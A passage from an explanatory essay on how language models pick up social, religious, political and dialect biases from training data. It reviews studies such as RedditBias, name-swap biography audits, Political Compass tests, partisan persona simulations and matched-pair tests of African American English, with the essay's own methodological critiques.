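Here c₁ and c₂ are the average vectors of words for two groups, such as Islam and Christianity. Cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. A positive result means the vector for w is more similar to c₁ than to c₂. Ferrer and colleagues then sorted the words with the strongest bias into subjects and ranked the subjects for each group.

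In r/atheism, crime and law ranked second among the subjects closest to Islam and 40th among those closest to Christianity. The words associated with Islam included "terroristic" and "uncivilized".

Ferrer and colleagues trained their embeddings from scratch on each subreddit, so the associations can't be left over from an earlier model, whereas the gaps in GPT-Neo's copies could be. But the associations describe the subreddit's text, and they don't show that a language model trained on r/atheism and a great deal of other text would treat a Muslim user differently. The ranking also picks out the most lopsided associations, which may be rare in the forum's conversations.

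RedditBias, a dataset of stereotyped phrases from Reddit comments, tests a language model directly. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, took phrases that express a stereotype about a minority and made a second version of each by swapping in the majority group, so that a phrase about Jews being greedy became one about Christians being greedy. This is a matched-pair test on single phrases. For each version they computed the model's perplexity:

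perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log qᵢ)

The phrase has n tokens, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Lower perplexity means the phrase was more predictable to the model. Barikeri and colleagues count the model as biased if the stereotyped versions have significantly lower perplexity on average.

DialoGPT is a small model that Microsoft trained on 147 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, after removing offensive text with a long list of banned words. When tested, it was significantly biased against Jews and Muslims. The differences for race and sexual orientation were not significant and leaned slightly the other way.

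Barikeri and colleagues suspect that racist and homophobic comments tend to contain the kind of words the filter caught, while religious stereotypes often appear in comments without offensive words. That explanation fits the results, but they had no unfiltered copy of DialoGPT to test it with. They also didn't compare DialoGPT with a model trained on other text, so we don't know how much of the religious bias came from Reddit.

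The result may also be due to the source of the phrases. People wrote the stereotyped ones on Reddit, while the swapped versions are artificial, so the originals might be more predictable to a good model of Reddit even without a stereotype. This can't fully explain the result, though, since the same difference existed for race and sexual orientation and produced no effect in those cases.

### Traits that models attach to names

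Most chatbots now avoid the kind of abuse the WallStreetBets copy produced. Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, looked for stereotypes that could remain in polite text. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones for Americans aged 18 to 80. The model then wrote a biography of about 100 words for each name, including the person's job and some good and bad traits. Gutman and Gilead removed the names and all references to religion, then had a model rate each character.

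In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), characters originally given Jewish names scored higher on competence, privilege, dominance, self-control and obsessiveness, and lower on likability and concern for the group over the individual. The biographies need not contain anything offensive. The paper quotes one about Zachary Oppenheimer, a "sharp-minded and ambitious financial analyst", and another about Curtis Stewart, who is stubborn and cynical but "brings history to life". When the researchers asked for fictional characters with the "Jewish" profile, the models kept choosing figures like Sherlock Holmes and Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*.

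According to Tel Aviv University, other models gave similar results, and so did hundreds of Americans who read the biographies without names. Their agreement shows that the pattern doesn't exist only in how one model rates another's writing.

Some of the difference may come from real averages. Surveys find that American Jews are more likely than other Americans to have a college degree, so a model that guessed characters' jobs from such statistics would also produce more privileged characters. It would still be applying a stereotype, and these averages don't explain why the characters were less likable. A bigger worry is that the first names differ too. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) gives Noah Weiss and Gabriel Horowitz as examples of the Jewish names, and Tyler Johnson and Kyle White as examples of the others. To many Americans, Tyler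 and Kyle suggest a different social class from Gabriel, whatever the surname. A cleaner test would change only the surname.

The finding also extends beyond one company and one group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models that rated people in texts where the name varied. Seventeen of them rated people with Arab names as more intelligent, and all 19 rated them as less compliant. The differences were mostly too weak to be statistically significant in any single model, and because the models learned from much the same web pages, their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Arab names as less angry, the opposite of the stereotype that earlier audits had found. An auditor who checks only for well-known stereotypes could easily miss the ones a model has.

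Both studies audited finished models, and novels and films have long featured clever, cold outsiders, so the traits may not come from social media.

### Resnik's argument that the bias is built in

The source of a stereotype may hardly matter if any large body of human writing would teach it. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is an unavoidable result of how these models learn.

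The argument uses the word "nurse" as its example. A nurse works in healthcare, often wears blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Resnik takes all three to be true of nurses in the United States today, but they differ in kind. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue is a current habit, and nobody minds if a model uses it. The tendency to wear a dress is also a current fact, but it would be wrong to meet two well-dressed strangers at a party and assume that the woman in the dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in the suit.

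Pretraining rewards a model for using all three facts because all three help it predict text. The training objective doesn't exclude any of them. According to Resnik, the model therefore has no basis for distinguishing a definition from a harmless generalization or a harmful one.

Resnik also offers a way to define harmful bias, by comparing what a model does when it has all the information in its input with what it would do without the information that ought not to count, such as gender:

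D( P(output | everything) ‖ P(output | everything except gender) )

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of this quantity, but I assume that is a mistake, because it would make the bias infinite for a model that ignores gender. A matched-pair test is a practical way to estimate something similar.

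Couldn't post-training remove the bias afterward? Resnik doubts it. Raters bring biases of their own, and norms change faster than companies can collect ratings. There is also a technical obstacle. Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward for answers that raters like, minus a penalty for straying from the pretrained model:

average reward − β × D( new model ‖ pretrained model )

The penalty helps keep the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. Under this penalty, the optimal new model multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. As an invented example, suppose a pretrained model calls a nurse of unstated gender "she" 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If "she" earns 1 point less than "he" and β is 0.5, the odds become 9 × e⁻², or about 1.2 to 1, and the model still writes "she" 55 percent of the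 time. A larger difference in reward would lower that figure. If two answers earn the same reward, perhaps because no rater ever saw the problem, the odds between them don't change.

This would explain how a chatbot can say admirable things about a group when asked directly and still make fictional characters colder when they have that group's surnames. Resnik compares removing bias to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. For example, when Barikeri and colleagues applied four methods for reducing bias to DialoGPT in the RedditBias experiments, the model often ended up with the opposite stereotype on subjects where it hadn't been significantly biased before, and associated "criminal" with white people.

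This argument convinces me that predicting text doesn't guarantee that a model will learn which generalizations are unfair. It doesn't follow that the model has no basis for learning this. Besides sentences in which nurses are women, people write complaints about being mistaken for a nurse and essays on why the assumption is insulting. To predict those well, a model has to learn something about when the generalization offends people. Resnik concedes that the article doesn't prove that models fail to encode which generalizations are unfair, but won't accept a model's good answers as evidence that they do, because bias can remain underneath. That is reasonable, but it means that settling the dispute requires looking inside models or using indirect tests like Gutman and Gilead's.

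Resnik assumes that models learn from a huge and essentially unselected sample of human writing, but acknowledges that this may not hold and that carefully selected text might lead to less bias.

### Filtering the training text, or leaving some of it in

Developers do select their training text, but selecting it thoroughly is hard. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of training text, for extremist and hateful writing. Language models picked out candidates, another model checked them, and Mattheis, who studies extremism, closely read 30 of those that passed. Ten contained extremist narratives and six contained hate speech. From this they estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, which would be 2.5 million of the roughly 5 billion documents in Dolma that aren't computer code.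 Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Dolma would still contain 250,000 such documents.

A stricter filter would also remove documents like the other 14, which included four news articles about extremism or terrorism and one text that argued against extremism. The definition of extremism also affects which documents are found. Nikolaev and Mattheis tried three definitions and read ten documents for each. Four of the ten found with a definition based on hostility between groups were plain hate speech, but none of the ten found with the British government's definition were. Blocking openly extremist websites would help only a little, since most of them supplied one document each to the sample and many of the other texts were comments on ordinary message boards.

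Even a perfect filter for hatred would keep the paragraph about Zachary Oppenheimer, since no sensible rule would delete a description of an ambitious financial analyst. The stereotype exists only in how often such paragraphs use a Jewish name, so a developer would have to rebalance the text rather than delete it.

Some evidence suggests that deleting hateful text can backfire. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained a series of small models, each with a billion adjustable numbers, on the same amount of clean web text. They then added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in shares from 0 to 25 percent. As expected, models with more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic replies, but they were also easier to correct.

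Li and colleagues mainly used steering to correct the model. They fitted probes to find the parts of the model whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity away from toxicity while the model was writing. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful, and post-training it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and other groups.

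| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained partly on 4chan text. It is therefore fairer to compare them at similar prediction losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.19. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.82, more than twice as high. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text exceeded 10 percent of the training data.

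Li and colleagues think the reason is that a model has fewer directions in its internal activity than concepts to represent, so concepts have to share directions. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, and pushing against it damages those concepts too. With more toxic examples, the direction overlaps less with others. In a toy model built to test this, a pattern's overlap with others fell sharply as the pattern became more common in the training data.

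This partly answers Resnik. The model only had to represent toxicity distinctly enough for people to find it and label it using human judgments. It didn't have to represent toxicity as bad. The same approach is much less certain to work for stereotypes. An insult is toxic in most contexts, but "ambitious" is a good word for a financial analyst and becomes a problem only when the model uses it more for one group than another, so there may be no single direction to push against.

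The approach also depends on someone applying the correction. Without it, the model whose training data included 4chan text was the more toxic of the two, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the correction.

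## Political assumptions: training on Reddit compared with training on news

Wald and Pfahler trained all six of their copies on forum posts, so their experiment can't show whether training on forums affects a model differently from training on newspapers. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for politics in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They used RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are long obsolete, so their numbers are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it compares social media directly with another kind of text.

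Feng and colleagues built six text collections of roughly equal size, with left, center and right versions from both Reddit and news. They sorted news articles by the ratings of AllSides, a company that grades outlets by political leaning, and took the partisan Reddit posts from existing lists of left-wing and right-wing subreddits. The "center" Reddit posts came from subreddits that aren't about politics. Each Reddit collection had between 800,000 and 950,000 posts. They used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful, because they didn't want to build hateful models and wanted to see how the remaining text would affect the models. They further trained a separate copy of each model on each collection.

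### Scoring the copies on 62 statements

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". People respond to each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and the test turns their answers into two scores from −10 to +10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from liberal to conservative.

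RoBERTa fills in missing words, so Feng and colleagues gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". They compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". They had GPT-2 write a short reply to each statement, then used another program to classify whether the reply agreed with the statement.

Training on left-leaning text generally moved the copies left, and training on right-leaning text generally moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and training on more text for longer didn't push the copies to the extremes. Text written after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually moved them further from the center than earlier text did.

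| RoBERTa trained further on | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suspect that social media users argue mostly about culture, while newspapers cover the economy more. That may be right, but the averages are hard to interpret. The left-leaning Reddit copy alone moved by 6 points, so the average size of the shifts in the three Reddit copies must be at least 2, yet the reported figure is 1.60. Perhaps leftward and rightward shifts partly cancel in the average. If so, a higher figure would mean that Reddit's influence was more lopsided, not necessarily stronger. RoBERTa's original training data also included a large collection of news articles, so additional news may have changed it less.

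### Who is a target, and who is credible

Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan copies of RoBERTa to recognize hate speech, using the same labeled examples for each. Any difference in how the copies classified a post therefore had to come from the political text or from chance. The table shows the results, in percent, for posts about two groups.

| Copy | Black people: accuracy | Hateful posts caught | Flagged posts that were hateful | Christians: accuracy | Hateful posts caught | Flagged posts that were hateful |
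|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | 89.9 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 87.8 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit, left | 89.8 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 87.7 | 74.1 | 81.7 |
| News, right | 88.8 | 85.3 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| Reddit, right | 88.0 | 87.4 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 78.3 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning copies were better at recognizing hatred of minorities, and right-leaning copies at recognizing hatred of dominant groups, such as white people. The accuracy figures mostly fit this conclusion, but the right-leaning Reddit copy was the worst of the four at recognizing hatred of men.

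The right-leaning Reddit copy caught slightly more attacks on Black people than any other copy. It was less accurate because it also flagged more harmless posts. The left-leaning copies missed 26 of every 100 hateful posts against Christians, while the right-leaning copies missed 18 and 21. For example, both right-leaning copies flagged a joke about priests abusing children, which the dataset labels as hateful, but neither left-leaning copy did.

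The joke's target could be Christians or an institution that covered up crimes. A classifier has to choose between them, so its verdict reflects an assumption about who can be a victim. Similarly, when a misinformation classifier can't check a claim, it may rely on the credibility it assigns to people who talk that way. Both left-leaning copies accepted a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water bills in Flint, Michigan, and both right-leaning copies accepted a false one about Trump and crime.

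The evidence for this is weaker across whole outlets. Feng and colleagues report that left- and right-leaning models were each stricter with the other side's media. They give only percentages, but these fit samples of 607 items from five left-leaning outlets and 222 from five right-leaning ones. The following counts of correct verdicts are calculated from those sample sizes.

| Copy | Left-leaning outlets, such as CNN (of 607) | Right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News (of 222) |
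|---|---|---|
| News, left | 531 | 203 |
| News, right | 538 | 195 |
| Reddit, left | 524 | 199 |
| Reddit, right | 537 | 201 |

The two copies trained on news show the expected pattern, but only by seven or eight items, which could easily be chance. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit text did better than the left-leaning one on both kinds of outlet. So the experiment shows that political text can change a model's judgments about people, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much.

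### What a model expects a partisan to believe

The compass test measures a model's own leaning, the positions it takes when nobody has told it whom to speak for. It doesn't measure what the model assumes about a Democrat, a Republican or an undecided voter. A chatbot could favor higher taxes and still predict a Republican's views accurately, or take no side and have a crude idea of both parties. For example, if a user writes, "I voted for Trump. When should my daughter get her flu shot?" and the chatbot begins by defending the safety of vaccines, it has assumed a doubt that the user never expressed.

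Social media text can teach a model what partisans like and dislike. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed and left out anyone who followed politicians from both parties. The tweets stop on April 10, 2020, when the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters, began asking people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100.

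Each copy completed sentences such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. For each of 30 people and groups, Jiang and colleagues predicted that the party whose copy was more positive would also give the higher rating in the survey. These predictions were right 97 percent of the time, averaged over five runs. Always guessing the Democrats would have been right 70 percent of the time. Searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their sentiment was right 93 percent of the time, about one item fewer than the language model.

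The test measures which party is warmer, but not by how much. The Democratic copy's most likely word to follow "Dr. Fauci is a" was "hero", and the Republican copy's was "liar". Yet the two parties' average ratings of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, were only 8.4 points apart. The Republican copy gave "liar" a probability of 3.0 percent and "hero" 2.1 percent, so it had learned a mixed opinion that looks like contempt if you see only the top word. The tweets it was trained on also came from committed partisans, and disproportionately from those who post a lot.

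### Do models exaggerate the parties' differences?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the two parties on ten ANES questions, most of them with a scale from 1 to 7 on which higher numbers are more conservative. They compared the answers with where Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves, using this formula:

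predicted Republican position = R + γ(R − D)

R and D are the average positions of each party's supporters. If γ is 0, the model is accurate, and a positive γ means that it places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. The average γ was 0.89 for GPT-4, 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and 0.44 for people who answered the same question in the survey. So if Republicans averaged 5 and Democrats 3 (invented numbers), people's estimate for Republicans would be 5.9 and GPT-4's would be 6.8. γ varied a lot from question to question.

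However, the models placed the parties, while R and D come from ordinary supporters. Politicians often take firmer positions than their voters, so part of the exaggeration could be accurate. This difference can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models answer as individual voters. They took respondents from three American surveys and told a model each one's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one. Simulated members of the same party also resembled each other more than real ones did. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

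OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest model, exaggerated the role of party the most, by a factor of 7.6. Party can't explain more than 100 percent of the variation in the model's answers, so it explained at most 13 percent among the real respondents. However, GPT-6.1-Sol took only one of the three surveys, and it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The two open models answered the questions separately and still exaggerated the role of party.

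*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tested a common way of simulating partisans and found that it matched the average difference in hostility between groups. But the effect size, which divides that difference by the spread of individual answers, was over 50 percent too large, so the simulated answers must have been only about two-thirds as spread out as real ones. Giving the simulated people longer life stories improved the fit.

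Some of this exaggeration comes from the prompt. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned ANES respondents into written personas, with lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and "You hate Donald Trump". The gap between feelings toward one's own party and the other party was 15 points out of 100 larger among the personas than in the survey. All the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same about Democrats. Removing the lines about love and hate brought the gap back to the survey's value, but the insults became less common only when the party label was also removed.

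Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats every line of a persona as an instruction, whereas a person who reports disliking Trump on a survey may seldom think about him. If so, social media would matter less as a cause, because a model could exaggerate someone's political views whenever their party is mentioned, whatever text it was trained on. Chatbot users would also have a reason to leave their party out of a question about flu shots.

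Models' errors vary by political party. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict individuals' answers about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, and its predictions leaned furthest toward skepticism. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar but smaller gap. GPT-5.4-mini did worst on Independents, whose party label is the least informative. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) found that models also underestimated Democratic voters' contact with Republicans.

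A model that exaggerates can still describe a party more accurately than the party's opponents do. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. A chatbot playing a Republican reflected Republicans' views far more accurately than the Democrats' own beliefs did. Republicans were much better at guessing Democrats' views, so they had less to learn from the chatbot.

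### Whether political questionnaires work on models

Feng and colleagues' scores depend on the compass test, and critics doubt that it measures anything stable in a language model. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* tested ChatGPT on the test's 62 statements in 2023, and GPT-4 declined to give opinions. Researchers usually get around such refusals by instructing the model to pick an option.

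Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how ordering a model to choose an answer affects its responses. Without that order, even the most compliant of their ten models gave a usable answer to only 76 percent of the statements, and three of the four GPT versions gave none. Most of the unusable answers gave arguments for both sides. If a model normally responds that way, the answer it gives when ordered to choose is doubtful evidence of what users will see.

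They also asked about each statement using ten phrasings that mean nearly the same thing, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Changing the wording moved GPT-3.5 from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic score and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social score. That is a distance of about 3 points, more than the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14. The temperature was zero, so randomness in choosing words can't explain these differences.

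A 3-point change from rewording is larger than either of Feng and colleagues' average social shifts, but only half the shift from left-leaning Reddit posts. Feng and colleagues tried several paraphrases and found the scores "moderately stable", but they tested different models from Röttger and colleagues. The small shifts in the Reddit and news copies are therefore poor evidence unless they persist after rewording.

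The problem persists in newer models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that wording, language and the order of the options all affected the scores of every model it tested that had more than a billion parameters. Rewording the questions can also create or erase an apparent difference between languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages differed by 2.1 points on the official questionnaire but by almost nothing on a paraphrased one.

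*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, while acknowledging that fixed choices miss much of what a model might write. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results offer some support, since both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten wordings. The test seems to measure which way a model leans more reliably than how far.

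Asking each question many times and in different wordings deals with part of the criticism. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues gave models 72 versions of each of 239 policy statements, including negated and reversed ones, and collected 30 answers to each version. A model that agrees with everything, or changes its answers with the wording, scores near zero. But this is still a questionnaire, and few users send one to a chatbot. Röttger later led a study of what models write about debated issues when asked for ordinary texts. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), those texts were much closer to the positions of American Democrats than to those of Republicans.

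### Where current models stand, and why

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 41 models with 60,000 Americans who had answered the same survey questions. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans +4.2, every model scored below zero, on the Democratic side. The exact positions warrant some of the same caution as compass scores, because they also come from survey questions, occasionally with "agree" and "disagree" listed as the options. But the Democratic lean matches the results from open-ended texts.

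Ceron and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data of three open models. They had other models label a sample of documents by political leaning. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and the much smaller post-training data had 4.5 to 6.3 times as many. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the data correlated with those in the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.88.

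The high correlation can't establish that the data caused the answers, as Ceron and colleagues note. The pretraining collections had such similar positions (their average correlation with each other was 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also didn't separate social media from the rest of the web, so the result doesn't show whether Reddit contributed more to the lean than newspapers did.

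The Grok models were the most conservative of the 41 on average. Training on posts from X might explain this, since X's news readers lean Republican and its owner, xAI, makes Grok. But xAI also chooses how to post-train Grok, and post-training can make a chatbot more conservative without any posts from X.

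## The same message from a different speaker: tests of dialect and gender

People who tell a chatbot their party choose to do so, but they often reveal their dialect or gender unintentionally, through a dropped verb or a mention of "my husband". The chatbot's answer may depend on these cues, and users can't notice because they don't see the answer it would have given someone else. A matched-pair test produces both answers so that they can be compared.

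### Building a pair

A tenant might write to a chatbot, "My heat been off since Monday and my landlord don't answer." This message follows the grammar of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. A tester would rewrite it in Standard American English with the same facts, "My heat has been off since Monday and my landlord doesn't answer", and give the chatbot each version in a new conversation.

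Before reading any answers, the tester should decide what to compare, such as whether the chatbot suggests calling a housing inspector. Otherwise it's too easy to find some difference between two long texts and build a theory on it. The tester needs many pairs about different problems, because a single pair proves little, and should also submit some messages twice unchanged, to learn how often the answer varies by itself.

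Making sure that the edit changes only one thing is harder. In African American English, a stressed "been" means that something has been true for a long time, so a careless edit can change the facts. A speaker of the dialect should check the pairs. Names can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, as Tyler and Gabriel probably did in Gutman and Gilead's biographies. An edit can also make a text look sloppy, which the tester can check for with a control version full of ordinary misspellings. If the chatbot rates the writer as poorly for the misspellings as for the dialect, it may be reacting to any unusual writing.

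Some differences between answers are appropriate. A man and a woman with the same chest pain may need different advice, so the test should use questions for which the speaker's dialect or gender ought not to change the answer.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the chatbot has to say whether the landlord is breaking the law, and the tester runs 1,000 invented pairs. In 900 of them, both versions get the same answer. In 65, only the standard version gets a "yes", and in 35, only the dialect version does. If dialect made no difference, each of these 100 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

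z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. Chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. In this example z is 30/10, or 3, and chance would produce a z at least that far from zero about 3 times in 1,000. The gap between the two dialects is 3 percentage points.

With only 100 pairs, the same chatbot would produce about ten disagreements, perhaps seven against three. Ten coin tosses come out at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the tester would have learned almost nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap, the tester needs roughly this many pairs:

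n = f × (2.8 / g)²

If the two versions of a message get different results in 10% of pairs, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between the versions takes about 870 pairs. Detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 7,800.

Pairing lets the tester use far fewer stories. If the two dialects came from unrelated stories, and about a fifth of the answers were "yes", the tester would need some 2,700 stories in each dialect to find the same 3-point gap, because differences between the stories would add noise. As with the wordings of the savings question, running a few pairs hundreds of times can't replace having more pairs.

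### Tweets in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and its prompts never mentioned race. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where the translation has "I am".

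The researchers put each tweet into sentences such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For the translated pairs, the score for an adjective x is the average of

log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English) ]

A positive score means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. Because the score uses probabilities, it can detect a shift too small to change the model's most likely word.

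Hofmann and colleagues also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, since speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things. Their main results combine both sets, so topic has some influence on them, though the two sets gave similar results overall. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, Google's T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to choose typical traits of ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. On average, the models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were less favorable than those in any of the human studies. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant",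 when the prompts named African Americans openly, but all negative when the prompts only used the dialect.

On average across 84 occupations, the models were also slightly less likely to associate a job with speakers of African American English. The average score was −0.046, or a probability about 4.5 percent lower. The kinds of jobs differed more, with psychologist, professor and economist the most weakly associated with the dialect and cook, soldier and guard among the most strongly associated. The strength of a job's association with the dialect explained 19 percent of the variation in job prestige.

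For the criminal judgments, Hofmann and colleagues invented trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. The models chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

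The models convicted most people on the basis of a tweet, so their conviction rates don't show how often a court's software would make mistakes. The differences between the rates matter more. The averages also depend heavily on old models, since GPT-2 and RoBERTa account for 36 of the 48 combinations of model, prompt and tweet set behind the conviction figures. However, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended in the same direction.

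To check whether the models were reacting to nonstandard writing in general, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against deviations from standard English explained the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to bring out the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features brought them out more strongly.

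### Retests on newer models

The gap persists in much newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* also includes a dialect test of 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

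| Question about the text or its writer | Change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap, in professionalism, is the least informative because a model might also call casual Standard American English unprofessional. The gaps in intelligence and hireability are harder to explain away, since each pair of texts had the same content. Fifteen introductions is a small sample, and asking about each one 50 times doesn't add variety, but a small sample is enough to detect gaps of 69 points.

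When the race cue was a name instead, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. An employer who tested a hiring tool by swapping names would conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or slightly favored them, and would miss a 31-point penalty for those who write in African American English.

Employers usually want to compare applicants, which may make the problem worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave Hofmann's 2,019 tweet pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, seeing either one tweet at a time or both versions together. The effect size was

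d = average difference in ratings / standard deviation of the differences

When the models received one tweet at a time, "articulate" showed a medium effect size (d) of 0.59 to 0.69 in favor of Standard American English. Presenting both tweets together raised DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by about half on average. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but some other versions of Llama didn't.

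When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in the prompt, the gaps grew for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model if the models were given both tweets. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that openly mentioning African Americans brought out favorable adjectives. But those mentions named a group of people rather than a dialect. A model may have learned to praise African Americans when a prompt mentions them without learning to do the same when it names their dialect.

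### The same misconduct by a man and a woman

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, found that models treated men more harshly than women, whereas tests of gender usually look for harm to women. Their test set, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which the user has clearly done something wrong and asks for an opinion. In one, the user runs an urban apiary with a partner and has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, while the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

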